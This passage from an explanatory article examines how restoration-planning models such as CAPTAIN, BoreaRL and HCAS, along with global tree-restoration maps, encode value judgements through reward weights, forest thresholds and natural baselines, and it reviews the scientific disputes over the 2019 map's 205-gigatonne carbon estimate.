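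Each *w* is the weight of one score. The carbon score depends on the carbon regained since the start, as a share of what the landscape had already lost. That loss is measured against a landscape without any human disturbance. The simulator contains the carbon figure for that landscape, whereas a real planner has to estimate it. The biodiversity score depends on how much of each species' population lies in restored cells and on how threatened the species is. The budget score is 1 minus the ratio of money spent to a reference budget.

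Silvestro and colleagues trained five policies with different weights.

| Policy | Carbon weight | Biodiversity weight | Budget weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

They then ran each policy in 100 simulations with 500 species. Policy 1 raised stored carbon by 24% on average and Policy 5 by 11%, but Policy 5 ended with 36% fewer Critically Endangered species than Policy 1 and 73% fewer Endangered ones. These categories come from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which runs from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable and Endangered to Critically Endangered.

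Most of the benefit to species came from giving biodiversity a small weight. Under Policy 1, 30% of species moved to a lower risk class, compared with between 71% and 76% under each of the other four policies, including Policy 2, which gave biodiversity a weight of 0.1. Carbon fell more gradually as its weight was reduced. A project aimed mainly at carbon could therefore help many more species with a modest loss of carbon, at least in the simulation.

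The effect of a weight depends on how far the score it multiplies can move, so Policy 2's weights of 0.4 for carbon and 0.1 for biodiversity don't mean that carbon counts four times as much. Suppose a better choice of cells could raise the biodiversity score by 0.5 but the carbon score by only 0.1. The biodiversity improvement would add 0.05 to the reward and the carbon improvement 0.04, so biodiversity would add more despite its smaller weight.

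The budget weight has the same problem. The reference budget is "arbitrarily large", and the larger it is, the less a given expense changes the score, so the budget can count for less than half of the objective even when its weight is 0.5. When the researchers later applied three of the policies to a real forest, all three policies still chose some expensive cells.

### The weights on extinction risk

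The biodiversity score contains a second set of weights, one for each risk class: 1 for Least Concern, 8 for Near Threatened, 16 for Vulnerable, 32 for Endangered and 64 for Critically Endangered, which add up to 121. If 30% of the individuals of a Least Concern species are in restored cells, the species contributes 0.3 × 1/121, or about 0.0025. The same share of a Critically Endangered species contributes 0.3 × 64/121, or about 0.1587.

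Silvestro and colleagues note that other measures of conservation priority also give more weight to species at higher risk. This supports increasing the weights with risk, but not the exact numbers. The step from Least Concern to Near Threatened multiplies a species' weight by eight, while every later step doubles it. Someone who thought the last step before extinction mattered most would choose different weights and could get a different map.

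The formula can also lower the score when a species recovers. Suppose the restored cells hold 30% of a Critically Endangered species' individuals and 30% of its natural range. Under the paper's rules, the species moves down two classes to Vulnerable, and the contribution from the same 30% falls from 0.1587 to 0.0397. The formula compensates for this only when a class is completely empty, by giving full credit for that class (0.529 for Critically Endangered). A decline can raise the score by moving a species into a class with a higher weight.

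The program can only restore cells, so it cannot raise its reward by causing a decline. The policies trained on this reward reduced the number of species at high risk. But designers would need to change the formula before giving the program other powers, such as logging some cells to pay for restoring others.

### When the action counts as the result

The main measure of success is how many species move to a lower risk class. At each step, the simulator reassesses every species by two criteria. The first is the number of restored cells the species occupies, as a share of its natural range. A share of 10–25% lowers its risk by one class, 25–50% by two, 50–80% by three, and more than 80% by four. The second criterion raises the risk again if the species now occupies much less land than at the start.

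A Vulnerable species might have a natural range of 100 cells and now live in 60 of them. If the program restores 12 of the 60, restored cells make up 12% of the natural range, and the species becomes Near Threatened at the next reassessment even if its population has not grown. The measure of success therefore partly counts the program's own action. The paper confirms this in its account of results for a real forest, which explains that some species stayed at high risk because the program had restored less than 25% of the suitable habitat for a Critically Endangered species or less than 10% for an Endangered one.

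The rule is partly reasonable, because stopping logging in part of a tree's range does reduce the danger to it, and the second criterion catches species that decline anyway. The comparison between policies is also fairly reliable, because all five restored the same number of cells. It shows that Policies 2–5 put those cells where threatened species live and that Policy 1 often did not. The absolute figures are less reliable, and the result that 71–76% of species improved is not a forecast of what the real Red List would record after such a programme.

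The simulator tracks every population, so the researchers could have measured success by population growth or by extinctions after 30 steps. The 2022 version did count extinctions, and in that simulation, protecting part of a species' range does not guarantee its survival.

### The price of a biodiversity credit

Carbon credits are easy to trade because a tonne of carbon has about the same effect on the climate wherever it is stored. Biodiversity credits have no agreed unit. In Colombia, one credit equals one hectare, regardless of how many species benefit. Silvestro and colleagues instead award a credit for each species that moves from one of the three threatened classes to Near Threatened or Least Concern.

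Money and carbon have arbitrary units in the simulation, so the researchers set the price of a carbon credit at the level where Policy 1 exactly recovers its costs. At that price, and with no payment for biodiversity, Policy 2 fails to recover 10% of its costs and Policy 5 about 50%. They then calculated the biodiversity credit price at which each policy would do as well financially as Policy 1. For Policies 3–5 the price is 2.6–3.5 carbon credits. For Policy 2 the paper gives 0.8 in one sentence and 1.2 in the next, so it is safest to assume that the two credits would need to be worth roughly the same. A carbon credit in the simulation is not a tonne of carbon, so these figures do not give the price of saving a species in tonnes of carbon.

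The credit's definition would also affect which species get help. A Vulnerable species earns a credit once restored cells where it lives cover 10% of its natural range. An Endangered species needs 25%, and a Critically Endangered one needs 50%. Each earns one credit, and a Critically Endangered species that improves only to Vulnerable earns none. A company selling these credits would do best to favor Vulnerable species, especially those with small ranges. CAPTAIN's reward instead gives Critically Endangered species four times the weight of Vulnerable ones. A project that chose its land using the reward but earned its income from the credits would have conflicting objectives.

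### Results for the Atlantic Forest

The Atlantic Forest of eastern South America is among the world's richest and most threatened ecosystems. The researchers mapped suitable habitat there for about 3,800 species of trees and shrubs and trained three of the policies further on these data. Each policy then selected 4,800 cells of 10 by 10 kilometres, about 30% of the region. The ranges below come from 30 runs.

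| Outcome | Policy 1 (carbon) | Policy 3 (equal weights) | Policy 5 (biodiversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon gained, tonnes per hectare | 69.3–70.0 | 54.3–58.8 | 30.1–36.9 |
| Species found in no restored cell | 42–55 | 3–16 | 2–8 |
| Endangered or Critically Endangered species still in those classes | 15–38 | 0–4 | 0–1 |

Policy 3 gives up roughly 18% of the carbon but cuts the number of species without any restored habitat to about a seventh. Policy 5 gives up much more carbon for a small further gain. The carbon policy favoured long stretches of coast, while the biodiversity policy chose scattered areas. Only 34.5% of the land that Policy 1 selected was also in Policy 5's plan. The table's second row is the strongest evidence about species here because it doesn't depend on the rules for changing risk classes. But it measures where species could live, according to habitat models, not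 whether they survive.

The recovery of this real forest and its species is simulated. Nobody had measured how fast most of these trees grow or how sensitive they are to disturbance, so the researchers drew those values at random. They also assigned missing Red List classes at random, in proportion to the known ones. Because of these gaps, different runs of Policy 5 agreed on only 74% of their selected land, compared with 94% for Policy 1. The carbon map is therefore more dependable than the biodiversity map, which could tempt a planner to favour carbon because it is better known.

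The researchers acknowledge several simplifications. The cost of a cell is the average of three proxies (travel time to towns, elevation and the value of crops) and leaves out fencing, planting and later care. The simulator doesn't track the age of trees, so carbon may build up faster than in a real forest. It assumes that disturbance disappears as soon as the program selects a cell, and that unrestored land stays as it is, with no further clearing. The researchers also say that final decisions depend on matters outside the model, such as political commitments, the supply of seedlings, and the interests of Indigenous and local communities. They have since proposed training CAPTAIN with feedback from people. Four of the eight authors are co-founders of Captain Technologies, which has an interest in the software's success.

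### From research maps to decisions

CAPTAIN's published applications are tests and planning studies. Silvestro described the Madagascar work as an experiment showing that the program can handle real data, and hoped it would guide planning later. One area the program picked out was the Sava region, which has long contained Marojejy National Park. This overlap is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the program would improve on what people already know.

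In *Identifying valuable forest habitats for conservation in north-western Germany*, Horn, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) used CAPTAIN to select 30% of the forests in North Rhine-Westphalia for ten species of forest birds. When the calculation also included the income that owners would forgo, the outcome for the most endangered birds was about as good. The result is a research map, and owners and officials would still have to agree to any reserve.

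A separate reinforcement-learning study covers all of Canada, which protects 14% of its land and waters and has promised to protect 30% by 2030. According to Sustainability in the Digital Age's *AI-driven study maps Canada's best opportunities for conservation and restoration* (2026), the study compared six scenarios for threatened species, carbon, intact ecosystems and surface water. The best conservation scenario combined threatened species with forest carbon that, if released, could not be recovered by 2050. The government's nature strategy includes AI among its tools, but the study's maps have no legal force. The study also doesn't fully account for the cost of converting land and leaves out climate change projections.

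### Rewards that put caution first

CAPTAIN's reward is an average over many simulated games, so a plan can score well and still do badly in a bad year. To correct this, Quintero Ossa and colleagues trained their version for New Zealand's seas only on the worst quarter of its games. This brought no overall improvement. Such training helps little when the simulator contains few serious dangers, and theirs had a single climate scenario and mild random disturbances, so the worst quarter looked much like the rest. Each trained policy produced exactly the same number of species in each risk class in all ten random tests.

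The size of each decision mattered more. When the program protected 17,000 cells in steps of 1,000, four of the 583 species ended up Endangered. When it protected the same number in steps of 50, none did with either the old training method or the new one. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Another approach is to build caution into the reward. Large parts of the boreal forest, which circles the far north, stand on permafrost, soil that stays frozen all year and holds a great deal of carbon. Dense conifers store carbon quickly, but they are dark and absorb summer heat that can thaw the ground. Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *BoreaRL*, built a simulator of such forests. Once a year for 50 years, a program decides how many trees to plant or thin and what share of the stand should be conifers. It has one reward for carbon and another for keeping the ground frozen:

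$$r_{thaw}=\frac{\text{cooling}-2.5\times\text{warming}}{40}$$

The two quantities are the heat that leaves the deep soil and the heat that enters it over the year, and the result stays between −1 and 1. Suppose 30 units of heat leave and 15 enter. The soil has cooled overall, so weighting the two equally would give a reward of 0.375. With the factor of 2.5 applied to the heat that enters, the reward is −0.19. The researchers count warming more heavily because thawed permafrost often cannot be restored, so a cold year doesn't make up for a warm one.

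With equal weights, the program accepted about 5 megajoules of warming, but with the factor it accepted only about 0.1. However, the cautious reward was the hardest to learn. Programs rewarded only for carbon improved quickly and raised the density of the forest to 1,280 trees per hectare, while those rewarded only for preventing thaw hardly improved and stayed near 1,000. Dsouza and colleagues warn that the lower density may reflect a failure to learn and should not be taken as a finding about forests.

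When the program had to handle many sites and priorities, a standard learning method scored 4.7, little better than the 4.3 from a simple rule of keeping 1,000 trees per hectare. The best method scored 8.5 by leaving some sites out of its training, mostly those where the ground was likely to warm. That made learning easier, but managers of those sites still need guidance. The researchers describe BoreaRL as a research test bed that would need calibration against field data before anyone used it to manage a forest.

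### Buildings on the shore of Lake Malawi

Lake Malawi has more than 1,000 fish species found nowhere else. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, Yao (2026) trained a program, again in simulation, to rearrange land uses on a 25-by-25-kilometre stretch of the lake's western shore. Each action converts up to a fifth of one grid cell from one use to another. The reward is the resulting change in the landscape's total value, which is calculated starting from a price for the benefits each land use provides.

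Those prices were US$295 per hectare per year for built-up land, $246 for crops, $238 for trees and $184 for rangeland. Replacing a hectare of trees with buildings therefore raised the total by $57. When Yao trained the program on the prices alone, it spread buildings across the landscape. The training had worked correctly, because adding buildings increased the reward.

Yao then added bonuses for keeping forest, crops and buildings in compact blocks, a bonus for trees beside water, and a penalty for crops or buildings there. A constraint prevented the program from putting new crops or buildings next to water. With these additions, the buildings stayed in clusters. In the main version, Yao also raised the value of crops by 35%, to $332, to represent farming methods that restore the soil. This increase alone made crops worth more than buildings, and the program mostly converted land to crops.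 Another constraint was meant to protect the water cycle by ending a run if evaporation from land and plants fell too far, but Yao set the limit at a 100% fall, so no plan could break it.

Even with the better reward, the program did worse than a very simple "greedy" rule, which tries every possible action, takes the one that raises the total value most, and repeats. On 24 test areas, the trained program increased the value by an average of 8.50 and the greedy rule by 12.95, and the greedy rule did better on every one. The greedy rule also removed every existing crop field and building that counted towards the shoreline penalty, bringing the penalty to zero, while the trained program still had a penalty of 0.357.

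Both methods used the same objective, so the objective was not the problem this time. The most likely explanation is that the trained program had no data on where the water was, although the shoreline penalty depended on it. Yao had left this data out because the program was not allowed to change the water. Yao also suggests that the training may have been too short, or that 2,500 possible actions were too many to explore. The greedy rule didn't need a map of the water because it calculated the full reward, including the shoreline penalty, for each action before choosing one.

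## Maps of where trees could grow and what counts as the natural state

CAPTAIN took its undisturbed landscape from a simulator, but planners of real restoration projects usually use potential natural vegetation, the plants that would grow in a place if people did not manage it. Bastin, Finegold and colleagues (2019), in *The global tree restoration potential*, used machine learning to estimate natural tree cover worldwide. They found room for another 0.9 billion hectares of tree canopy, which they said could store 205 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon, or about 20 years of human emissions at the then-current rate. Their map helped launch a worldwide tree-planting movement and started a dispute over how much of the supposedly missing forest is healthy grassland.

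### How the 2019 map works

Bastin and colleagues used protected areas as examples of nature with little human influence. They examined images of 78,774 half-hectare plots in these areas and recorded how much of each plot lay under tree canopy. They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning model that averages the predictions of many simple decision rules, to predict canopy cover from ten features of each site, including temperature, rainfall, elevation and soil. In tests on plots held back from training, the model explained about 71% of the variation in tree cover. Finally, they used the model to predict canopy cover for the rest of the world's land.

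The predictions add up to 4.4 billion hectares of canopy. To find out how much of it is missing today, the researchers subtracted present tree cover and left out cropland and cities, as Earth Map's *Restoration potential* explains to users of an online tool that offers the map. In symbols:

$$\text{restoration potential}=\sum_i A_i\,(P_i-C_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the area of map cell *i*, $P_i$ is the share of it that trees could cover, and $C_i$ is the share they cover now. A 100-hectare cell where trees could cover 60% and now cover 20% adds 40 hectares. The 0.9 billion hectares are therefore solid canopy, and the new trees would be spread over about 1.66 billion hectares of land. More than half of the added canopy would be in six countries. Bio4Climate's *The global tree restoration potential, Bastin et al. 2019* lists them, with Russia first (151 million hectares), then the United States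 (103 million) and Canada (78 million).

To estimate carbon storage, Bastin and colleagues multiplied the area of new canopy in each biome (a broad type of environment, such as tundra or tropical grassland) by the carbon that a hectare there typically holds.

The ten features describe present conditions, but forests change those conditions. In *Forest restoration*, one of several critiques that *Science* published in October 2019, Sheil, Bargués-Tobella and colleagues pointed out that new trees can use up groundwater in one place and bring more rain in another, so the land suitable for trees could shrink or grow as people planted it. The map of cities also had large gaps. In another letter, Luedeling and colleagues noted that more than 2.5 billion people lived in areas that the tree map showed as available, including all of Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo.

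### Value judgements in the map

As Bastin and colleagues stressed in their reply to the critics, they had estimated where trees can exist and had taken no position on where people should plant them. But they called the difference between predicted and present cover "restoration potential", which implies that a place with fewer trees than the model predicts has been damaged. A planner who sets a program to close that gap has adopted the objective of adding trees until every place matches the prediction.

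The definition of forest is one of the choices behind this objective. Bastin and colleagues counted land as forest if trees could cover at least 10% of it. At that threshold, a rainforest site where trees would naturally cover 90% of the ground, a woodland where they would cover 45%, and a savanna where they would cover 20% all count as forest. At 30%, the savanna no longer counts, and at 60%, only the rainforest does. Ecologists can measure the canopy in each place, but they can't determine the right threshold by measurement.

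Another choice is to use protected areas as the natural state. If a reserve has lost its elephants, or if its managers put out every fire, more trees may grow there, and the model will learn to treat the extra trees as natural. Reserves are also an uneven sample of the land. *Comment on “The global tree restoration potential”* (Veldman, Aleman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the western Llanos, a huge savanna region in Colombia. The original paper's map gives it a potential tree cover of 75–100%, presumably because the nearest protected areas are in tropical forest. The map also marks parts of some protected areas, including Yellowstone National Park in the United States, as places for more trees, even though the method treats protected areas as already natural.

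The phrase "natural vegetation" has several meanings. According to *Global mapping of potential natural vegetation*, a mapmaker has to state a time period, because the vegetation that suits a place changes with its climate. The mapmaker also has to decide whether to include only living native species, extinct ones too, or any species at all. If extinct species are left out, a plain that giant grazing animals once kept open might count as woodland instead of grassland.

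The map also contains implicit weights for some land uses. Bastin and colleagues removed all cropland, which ruled out any loss of crops, but kept grazing land and gave no weight to herders' losses. Delzeit and colleagues calculated that leaving out grazing land would reduce the stored carbon by 57%. Bastin and colleagues answered that farmers can add some trees to pasture without producing less food. That is plausible where the added tree cover is sparse, but the map does not show where herders would agree to it.

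### Savannas, fire and drylands

The most consequential objection concerns grasslands and savannas. Veldman and colleagues write that fire and large plant-eating animals have kept these landscapes open for millions of years, since long before there were people. Many species there need open ground, and dense trees replace them with a less varied community. Restoring a savanna therefore often means cutting down trees and burning the grass. A map of missing trees cannot show where either is needed, because it has no way to mark a place as having too many trees.

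The model had no data on fire. Bastin and colleagues replied that fires and large animals occur in protected areas too, so the plots already reflected their effects. This is only partly convincing. *Spatial modeling of forest-savanna bistability* describes satellite data from parts of sub-Saharan Africa with 1,000–2,000 millimetres of rain a year, where trees usually cover either less than about 40% of the ground or more than about 70%. Forest and savanna can both persist under the same rainfall, and a fire or drought can turn one into the other.

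A model that predicts averages will do badly in such places. Imagine ten reserves with the same climate and soil, five savannas with 20% tree cover and five forests with 80%. Because the features are identical, the best single prediction for all ten is 50%, which is wrong for every reserve. Each savanna then appears to be missing 30 percentage points of tree cover. Bastin and colleagues acknowledged high uncertainty at intermediate tree cover and attributed it to the rarity of such cover, which fits this account. They show the uncertainty on a separate map, so a reader who sees only the total of 0.9 billion hectares would not know about it.

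In drylands, estimates of current tree cover can also be wrong, because satellite-based maps tend to miss scattered trees. If trees could cover 15% of a dry plain and already do, but the land-cover map records 5%, subtracting current cover from potential cover shows a shortage that does not exist. The ecologist Matthew Fagan showed in 2020 that this error inflates the restoration potential of dry regions on some global maps. Better images can correct the error, though the question of whether a savanna ought to have more trees would remain.

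Bastin and colleagues also defended planting trees in drylands. They cited evidence that soil and vegetation have deteriorated across about 9% of the world's drylands, affecting some 500 million people, and that trees can help the soil recover. They agreed that forest should not replace natural grassland. The two sides therefore agree on the principle but disagree about which open land is natural and which is degraded, and a map of tree cover alone does not show the difference.

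### The dispute over 205 gigatonnes

Veldman and colleagues recalculated the carbon in two stages. They first corrected the soil carbon. The 2019 figures for carbon gained from new trees included all the carbon in a mature ecosystem, even what was already in the ground. In tropical grasslands, for instance, the original figure was 283 tonnes per hectare of new canopy, including 84 in the soil. Veldman and colleagues found that trees would add only about 12 tonnes to the soil, which lowers the gain to about 211 tonnes. They then excluded whole biomes where they thought planting trees for carbon would do harm.

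| Biome | 2019 estimate | After soil correction | After removing biomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical grasslands | 53.5 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Boreal (far northern) forests | 42.6 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Tropical moist broadleaf forests | 27.4 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Temperate broadleaf forests | 16.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| All others | 64.2 | 23.2 | 12.7 |
| Total | 205 | 107 | 42 |

The soil correction is a matter of fact, but the removal of biomes combines physics with values. About 17 gigatonnes of the removed carbon come from boreal forest, tundra and mountain grassland, where trees are darker than the snow or grass they replace. Veldman and colleagues say that the resulting warming outweighs the cooling from the stored carbon. Nearly all the rest, about 49 gigatonnes, is carbon that trees might store in grasslands, savannas and shrublands. Some of it would burn, but Veldman and colleagues exclude all of it mainly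 because adding trees there would harm wildlife, water supplies and grazing. In CAPTAIN's terms, they gave carbon from these biomes a weight of zero, whereas someone who cared only about carbon would keep part of it.

Lewis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the soil and compared the result with four other methods, which gave 89–108 gigatonnes for the same area. Bastin and colleagues replied that most of those methods counted whole hectares of forest land instead of hectares of canopy, so the critics should have used 1.66 billion hectares, which would almost double their totals. That argument holds only if the forests in the other studies were as sparse as those in the 2019 map, where new canopy would cover an average of 54% of the ground. If those forests were dense, the critics' comparison is fairer.

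The reply also gave a new calculation that subtracts existing carbon. The result depends on the assumed canopy cover of a typical forest. If a forest holds 200 tonnes of carbon per hectare and trees cover half the ground, a full hectare of canopy corresponds to 400 tonnes, but if trees cover all the ground, it corresponds to 200. Depending on this assumption, restored land would hold 206–349 gigatonnes. Bastin and colleagues subtracted the 73 gigatonnes already in the land's soil and plants, which left 133–276. The midpoint is again 205, which they presented as confirmation of the original estimate. But the original multiplication gives 205 without subtracting existing carbon, so the agreement looks like a coincidence, and the width of the range is more informative than its midpoint.

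Bastin and colleagues conceded that dark forests could warm some northern regions, though they considered calculating this effect beyond the scope of their study. The effect matters because a quarter of the new canopy is in boreal forest and tundra. They also corrected the paper's abstract, which had called tree restoration "our most effective climate change solution to date". Friedlingstein and colleagues had objected that trees can only delay warming unless people stop burning fossil fuels. Bastin and colleagues replied that they had meant the amount of carbon trees could remove from the air and had never proposed planting as a replacement for cutting emissions.

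### From map to planting pledge

By then the map had reached policymakers. In 2019 UN-REDD, the United Nations programme on reducing emissions from deforestation, promoted the study in *tree restoration most effective climate drawdown strategy* and announced tools for identifying land with the physical potential for restoration. Several of the map's authors worked for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation*, credit the map with launching the Trillion Trees movement. The charity Plant-for-the-Planet had already started a Trillion Tree Campaign in 2018, but the map supplied a scientific case for planting on that scale.

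An earlier map, the Atlas of Forest Landscape Restoration Opportunities of 2011, used the same 10% threshold and showed even more room, about 2.5 billion hectares. With a threshold that low, a government can promise to restore "forest" in a country that is mostly savanna. Researchers have cited the atlas, the 2019 map and three similar global maps more than 6,000 times.

This has happened in Africa, where governments have joined AFR100, a programme that aims to restore 100 million hectares by 2030. *Conflation of reforestation with restoration is widespread* (Parr, te Beest and Stevens, 2024) found that the pledges include savanna and other land that is not naturally forest. Parr and Stevens had also signed Veldman's comment, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the pledges against a vegetation map.

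People were planting trees in the wrong biomes before these maps existed. In a commentary for Mongabay (2025), Willem Ferwerda, founder of the restoration charity Commonland, describes a project that the carmaker Hyundai started in 2008 to offset carbon emissions. It was meant to create 1,200 hectares of forest in Brazil's Cerrado, on land that was mainly scrub and grassland. The project never gained certification and produced no offsets.

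### Eighty-nine maps and 23 million hectares of agreement

Fesenmyer and colleagues set out to build a map that answered the criticisms. They first reviewed 89 reforestation maps published between 2011 and 2022, of which 7 covered the world, 10 covered regions, 15 covered countries and 57 covered smaller areas. Most mapmakers defined forest, worked out where it could grow and removed places where planting was impossible. Many also removed places where planting seemed unwise. The mapmakers had no common standard for any of these steps. For example, some treated cropland as an opportunity for new forest, while others ruled it out.

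Four of the global maps exclude places where adding trees would be unwise: the atlas, the 2019 map, and the maps by Bronson Griscom's and Wayne Walker's research teams. Each marks between 678 million and 2,509 million hectares as suitable. In total, 4,288 million hectares are suitable on at least one map, but only 23 million, about half of one percent, are suitable on all four.

The maps agree much more about where forest could grow before any land is excluded. Fesenmyer and colleagues compared this step for the atlas, the 2019 map, Walker's map and a restoration priority map by Bernardo Strassburg's team, and all four agreed on 57% of their combined area. Most of the disagreement therefore arises later, when mapmakers decide which land to exclude and which datasets to use for it. Some of this disagreement is technical, because the maps use images of different ages and levels of detail, and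 some comes from judgements such as whether pasture is available.

### What each exclusion removes

For their own map, Fesenmyer and colleagues raised the threshold from 10% to 60% tree cover, which excludes savannas and open woodlands. They began with land where the 2019 map predicts at least 60% cover, Walker's map predicts dense forest, and both predictions have low uncertainty. They then removed land in stages. Areas are in millions of hectares.

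| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Land where both maps predict dense forest | | 2,393 |
| Without land that burned at least twice in about 20 years, apart from cropland | 150 | 2,242 |
| Without existing forest, open water, bare ground and permanent ice | 1,937 | 305 |
| Without cropland, built-up land, peatland, wetland and places where dark trees would cause net warming | 110 | 195 |

Existing forest accounts for 1,914 million of the hectares removed in the third row, because most land that can support dense forest already has it. In the last row, cropland makes the largest difference. Allowing trees on it raises the total from 195 million to 255 million hectares.

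The final figure is 71–92% below those of the four earlier maps. New forest on the 195 million hectares would remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 30 years, after allowing for the warming effect of dark trees. That is roughly 5% of global emissions from fossil fuels and land clearing in 2022. It is far less than the 2019 paper suggested, though Fesenmyer and colleagues still consider reforestation the largest available option for removing carbon from the air.

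They also changed their assumptions one or two at a time, which shows how far the answer depends on each of them.

| Change | Result, in millions of hectares |
|---|---|
| None | 195 |
| Different map of existing forest | about 199 |
| Different map of cropland | about 208 |
| Keep land that burns often | about 242 |
| Threshold of 50% | about 265 |
| Threshold of 30%, with open forest included | 845 |
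| Threshold of 30%, with open forest and land that burns often | 1,135 |

Replacing a dataset changes the world total by a few percent, although it makes a large difference in some regions. Changing the definition of forest can more than quadruple the total, so better satellites are unlikely to end the dispute. With the loosest definition in the table, the new method gives more land than either Griscom's or Walker's map.

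Veldman, Fagan and several other critics of the earlier maps co-authored the new one, and its 60% threshold follows their view that savannas should not count as forest. The threshold protects grassland but leaves out some woodland. If people have cleared a woodland where trees naturally cover 45% of the ground, the new map gives it a restoration potential of zero. Fesenmyer and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap where invasive plants have made fires more frequent, since controlling those fires might bring back a real forest. They call their choices conservative, which is fair if the worst mistake is planting trees on a savanna, but less so if it is leaving a cleared woodland bare.

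The researchers drew seven smaller maps from the 195 million hectares, each for a different goal, rather than ranking the land. Limiting the map to countries with secure land rights leaves 116 million hectares, and limiting it to slopes and floodplains where trees would improve water quality leaves 71 million. A government that wants to plant only inside legally protected areas, where the carbon may be safest, has 6.3 million. Only half a million hectares meet all seven goals, so a planner who turned every goal into a constraint would have almost nowhere to plant and would have to decide which goals to give up.

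Countries have pledged to restore 327 million hectares of forest, more than the smaller total of 195 million and more than the 305 million available before the last set of exclusions. They could meet the pledges partly by improving existing forests. If they count only new trees, they will have to plant on farmland or on land that Fesenmyer and colleagues do not regard as forest.

### Several natural states for the same land

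Bastin's next map came much closer to the critics' position, showing grassland as its own type of cover rather than only as land with few trees. According to the University of Liège's *Restoring nature beyond forests*, Bastin led a team in 2025 that used more than 40,000 surveys from protected areas to predict three kinds of natural cover instead of one. The team estimated that, excluding ice and cities, trees would naturally dominate 43% of the world's land, grasses and shrubs 39%, and bare ground 18%.

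The team also added fire and large wild herbivores to the model. In 2019 Bastin and colleagues had argued that they could not include fire because nobody can separate natural fires from those that people start. The new map avoids that problem with an online tool where land managers can choose how often fires occur or bring back grazing animals, and see which vegetation the model predicts.

On at least 675 million hectares, the same land could be forest or savanna, or scrub or grassland, depending on these settings. Bastin describes the alternatives as equally legitimate natural states. In some regions, managing fire and grazing affects the vegetation more than the climate change expected by 2050 will. Ferwerda's examples in Mongabay are the Dinaric Alps in southeastern Europe and the savannas of West Africa.

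A planning program that scores land by its distance from the natural state needs a single natural state for each place. For example, a hectare with 30% tree cover might have 15% if it burned often and 75% if it rarely burned. The program would recommend halving the tree cover if it used the first figure as its baseline and more than doubling it if it used the second. Both baselines come from the same model and data, which give the program no basis for choosing between them, so a person has to decide how often the land should burn before the program can score it.

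This does not make every baseline arbitrary, because the 675 million hectares are only about 5% of the world's ice-free land. On most of the rest, the model predicts one main type of vegetation across the range of fire and grazing it considers, so planting dense forest in a desert would still be a mistake. But the 5% includes many of the places where forest and savanna meet, and people have argued most about those places since 2019.

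The new map still relies on data from protected areas, and potential natural vegetation by definition excludes human management. This definition is hard to apply where people have managed the land for thousands of years. In southwestern Australia, the Noongar people have long used controlled burning, which encourages native grasses and shrubs and makes destructive wildfires less likely. A baseline without people would exclude those fires, so the landscape they maintain would count as a departure from nature.

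## Australia's habitat condition maps and shifting baselines

A program that measures damage by comparison with healthy-looking places will miss whatever those places have already lost. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described the same mistake among fisheries scientists and called it shifting baseline syndrome. Scientists tended to take the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and to measure later changes against them. By the time the next generation started work there were fewer fish, and the new scientists took that lower level as normal, so they overlooked the earlier decline.

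Pauly wanted scientists to take old stories seriously. In the 1920s a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his nets. By 1995 bluefin had disappeared from much of the region, and a scientist with only modern catch data would not have known they had ever been there.

Later evidence mostly supports the idea. In *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, Pauly (2016) used photographs of anglers' trophies at Key West, Florida, from 1956, the 1980s and 2007. Loren McClenachan estimated from such photographs that the average trophy fish shrank from about 20 kilograms to 2.3, yet the anglers in the later pictures look just as pleased. In 2005 Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues reported that old fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California named five times as many depleted species as young ones did. Older people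 may just be nostalgic, so Papworth and colleagues argued in 2009 that researchers must check memories against records of actual changes. They did this with villagers' memories of local birds in Yorkshire, England, and still found signs of the syndrome.

### How HCAS scores a place

The Habitat Condition Assessment System (HCAS) scores habitat across Australia from 0 (the ecosystem is gone) to 1 (it is in reference condition). CSIRO, the national science agency, develops it with the federal environment department. HCAS learns from satellite data but does not choose actions. Williams, Ferrier and colleagues explain in *Overcoming Key Challenges of Satellite-based Monitoring of Ecosystem Condition* why greenness alone would be a poor score. From space, a natural grassy woodland can look identical to a once-dense forest that people have opened up for livestock. HCAS therefore compares each place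 with reference sites, the most intact places remaining in similar environments.

Version 2.3 works in five steps:

1. It reduces 18 years of images of each grid cell to seven numbers. These describe how much of the ground lies under lasting green cover, seasonal green cover, dead plant litter or nothing at all.
2. A statistical model learns from about 100,000 reference sites how these numbers depend on climate, soil and landform. It then predicts what every cell in Australia would look like in reference condition.
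3. For each cell, the program finds the 50 reference sites within 200 kilometres that the model expects to look most similar. It keeps the 20 that actually do look most similar.
4. It compares the actual difference between the cell and each of the 20 sites with the difference the model predicts, and works out how likely such a gap would be between two intact places.
5. It averages the 20 probabilities, counting the most comparable sites more heavily, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

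The difference between a cell and a reference site is the sum of the gaps between their numbers:

$$d=\sum_k |v_k-r_k|$$

Here $v_k$ is one of the cell's numbers and $r_k$ is the corresponding number for the reference site. Suppose there were only two numbers and no step to put them on a common scale. If the cell has 20% lasting green cover and 40% bare ground, and the reference site has 50% and 10%, the difference is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the model predicts a difference of 0.1, the cell is probably degraded. If it predicts 0.6, perhaps because the reference site is much wetter, the cell may be healthy.

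Step 3 allows for land that could naturally be either forest or savanna, since the 50 candidates for a savanna cell can include savanna. But the reference data may also contain degraded places that nobody noticed. If a few of these are among the 50, they are the most likely to resemble a degraded cell, so the program will tend to pick them and give the cell too high a score.

### Who chooses the reference sites

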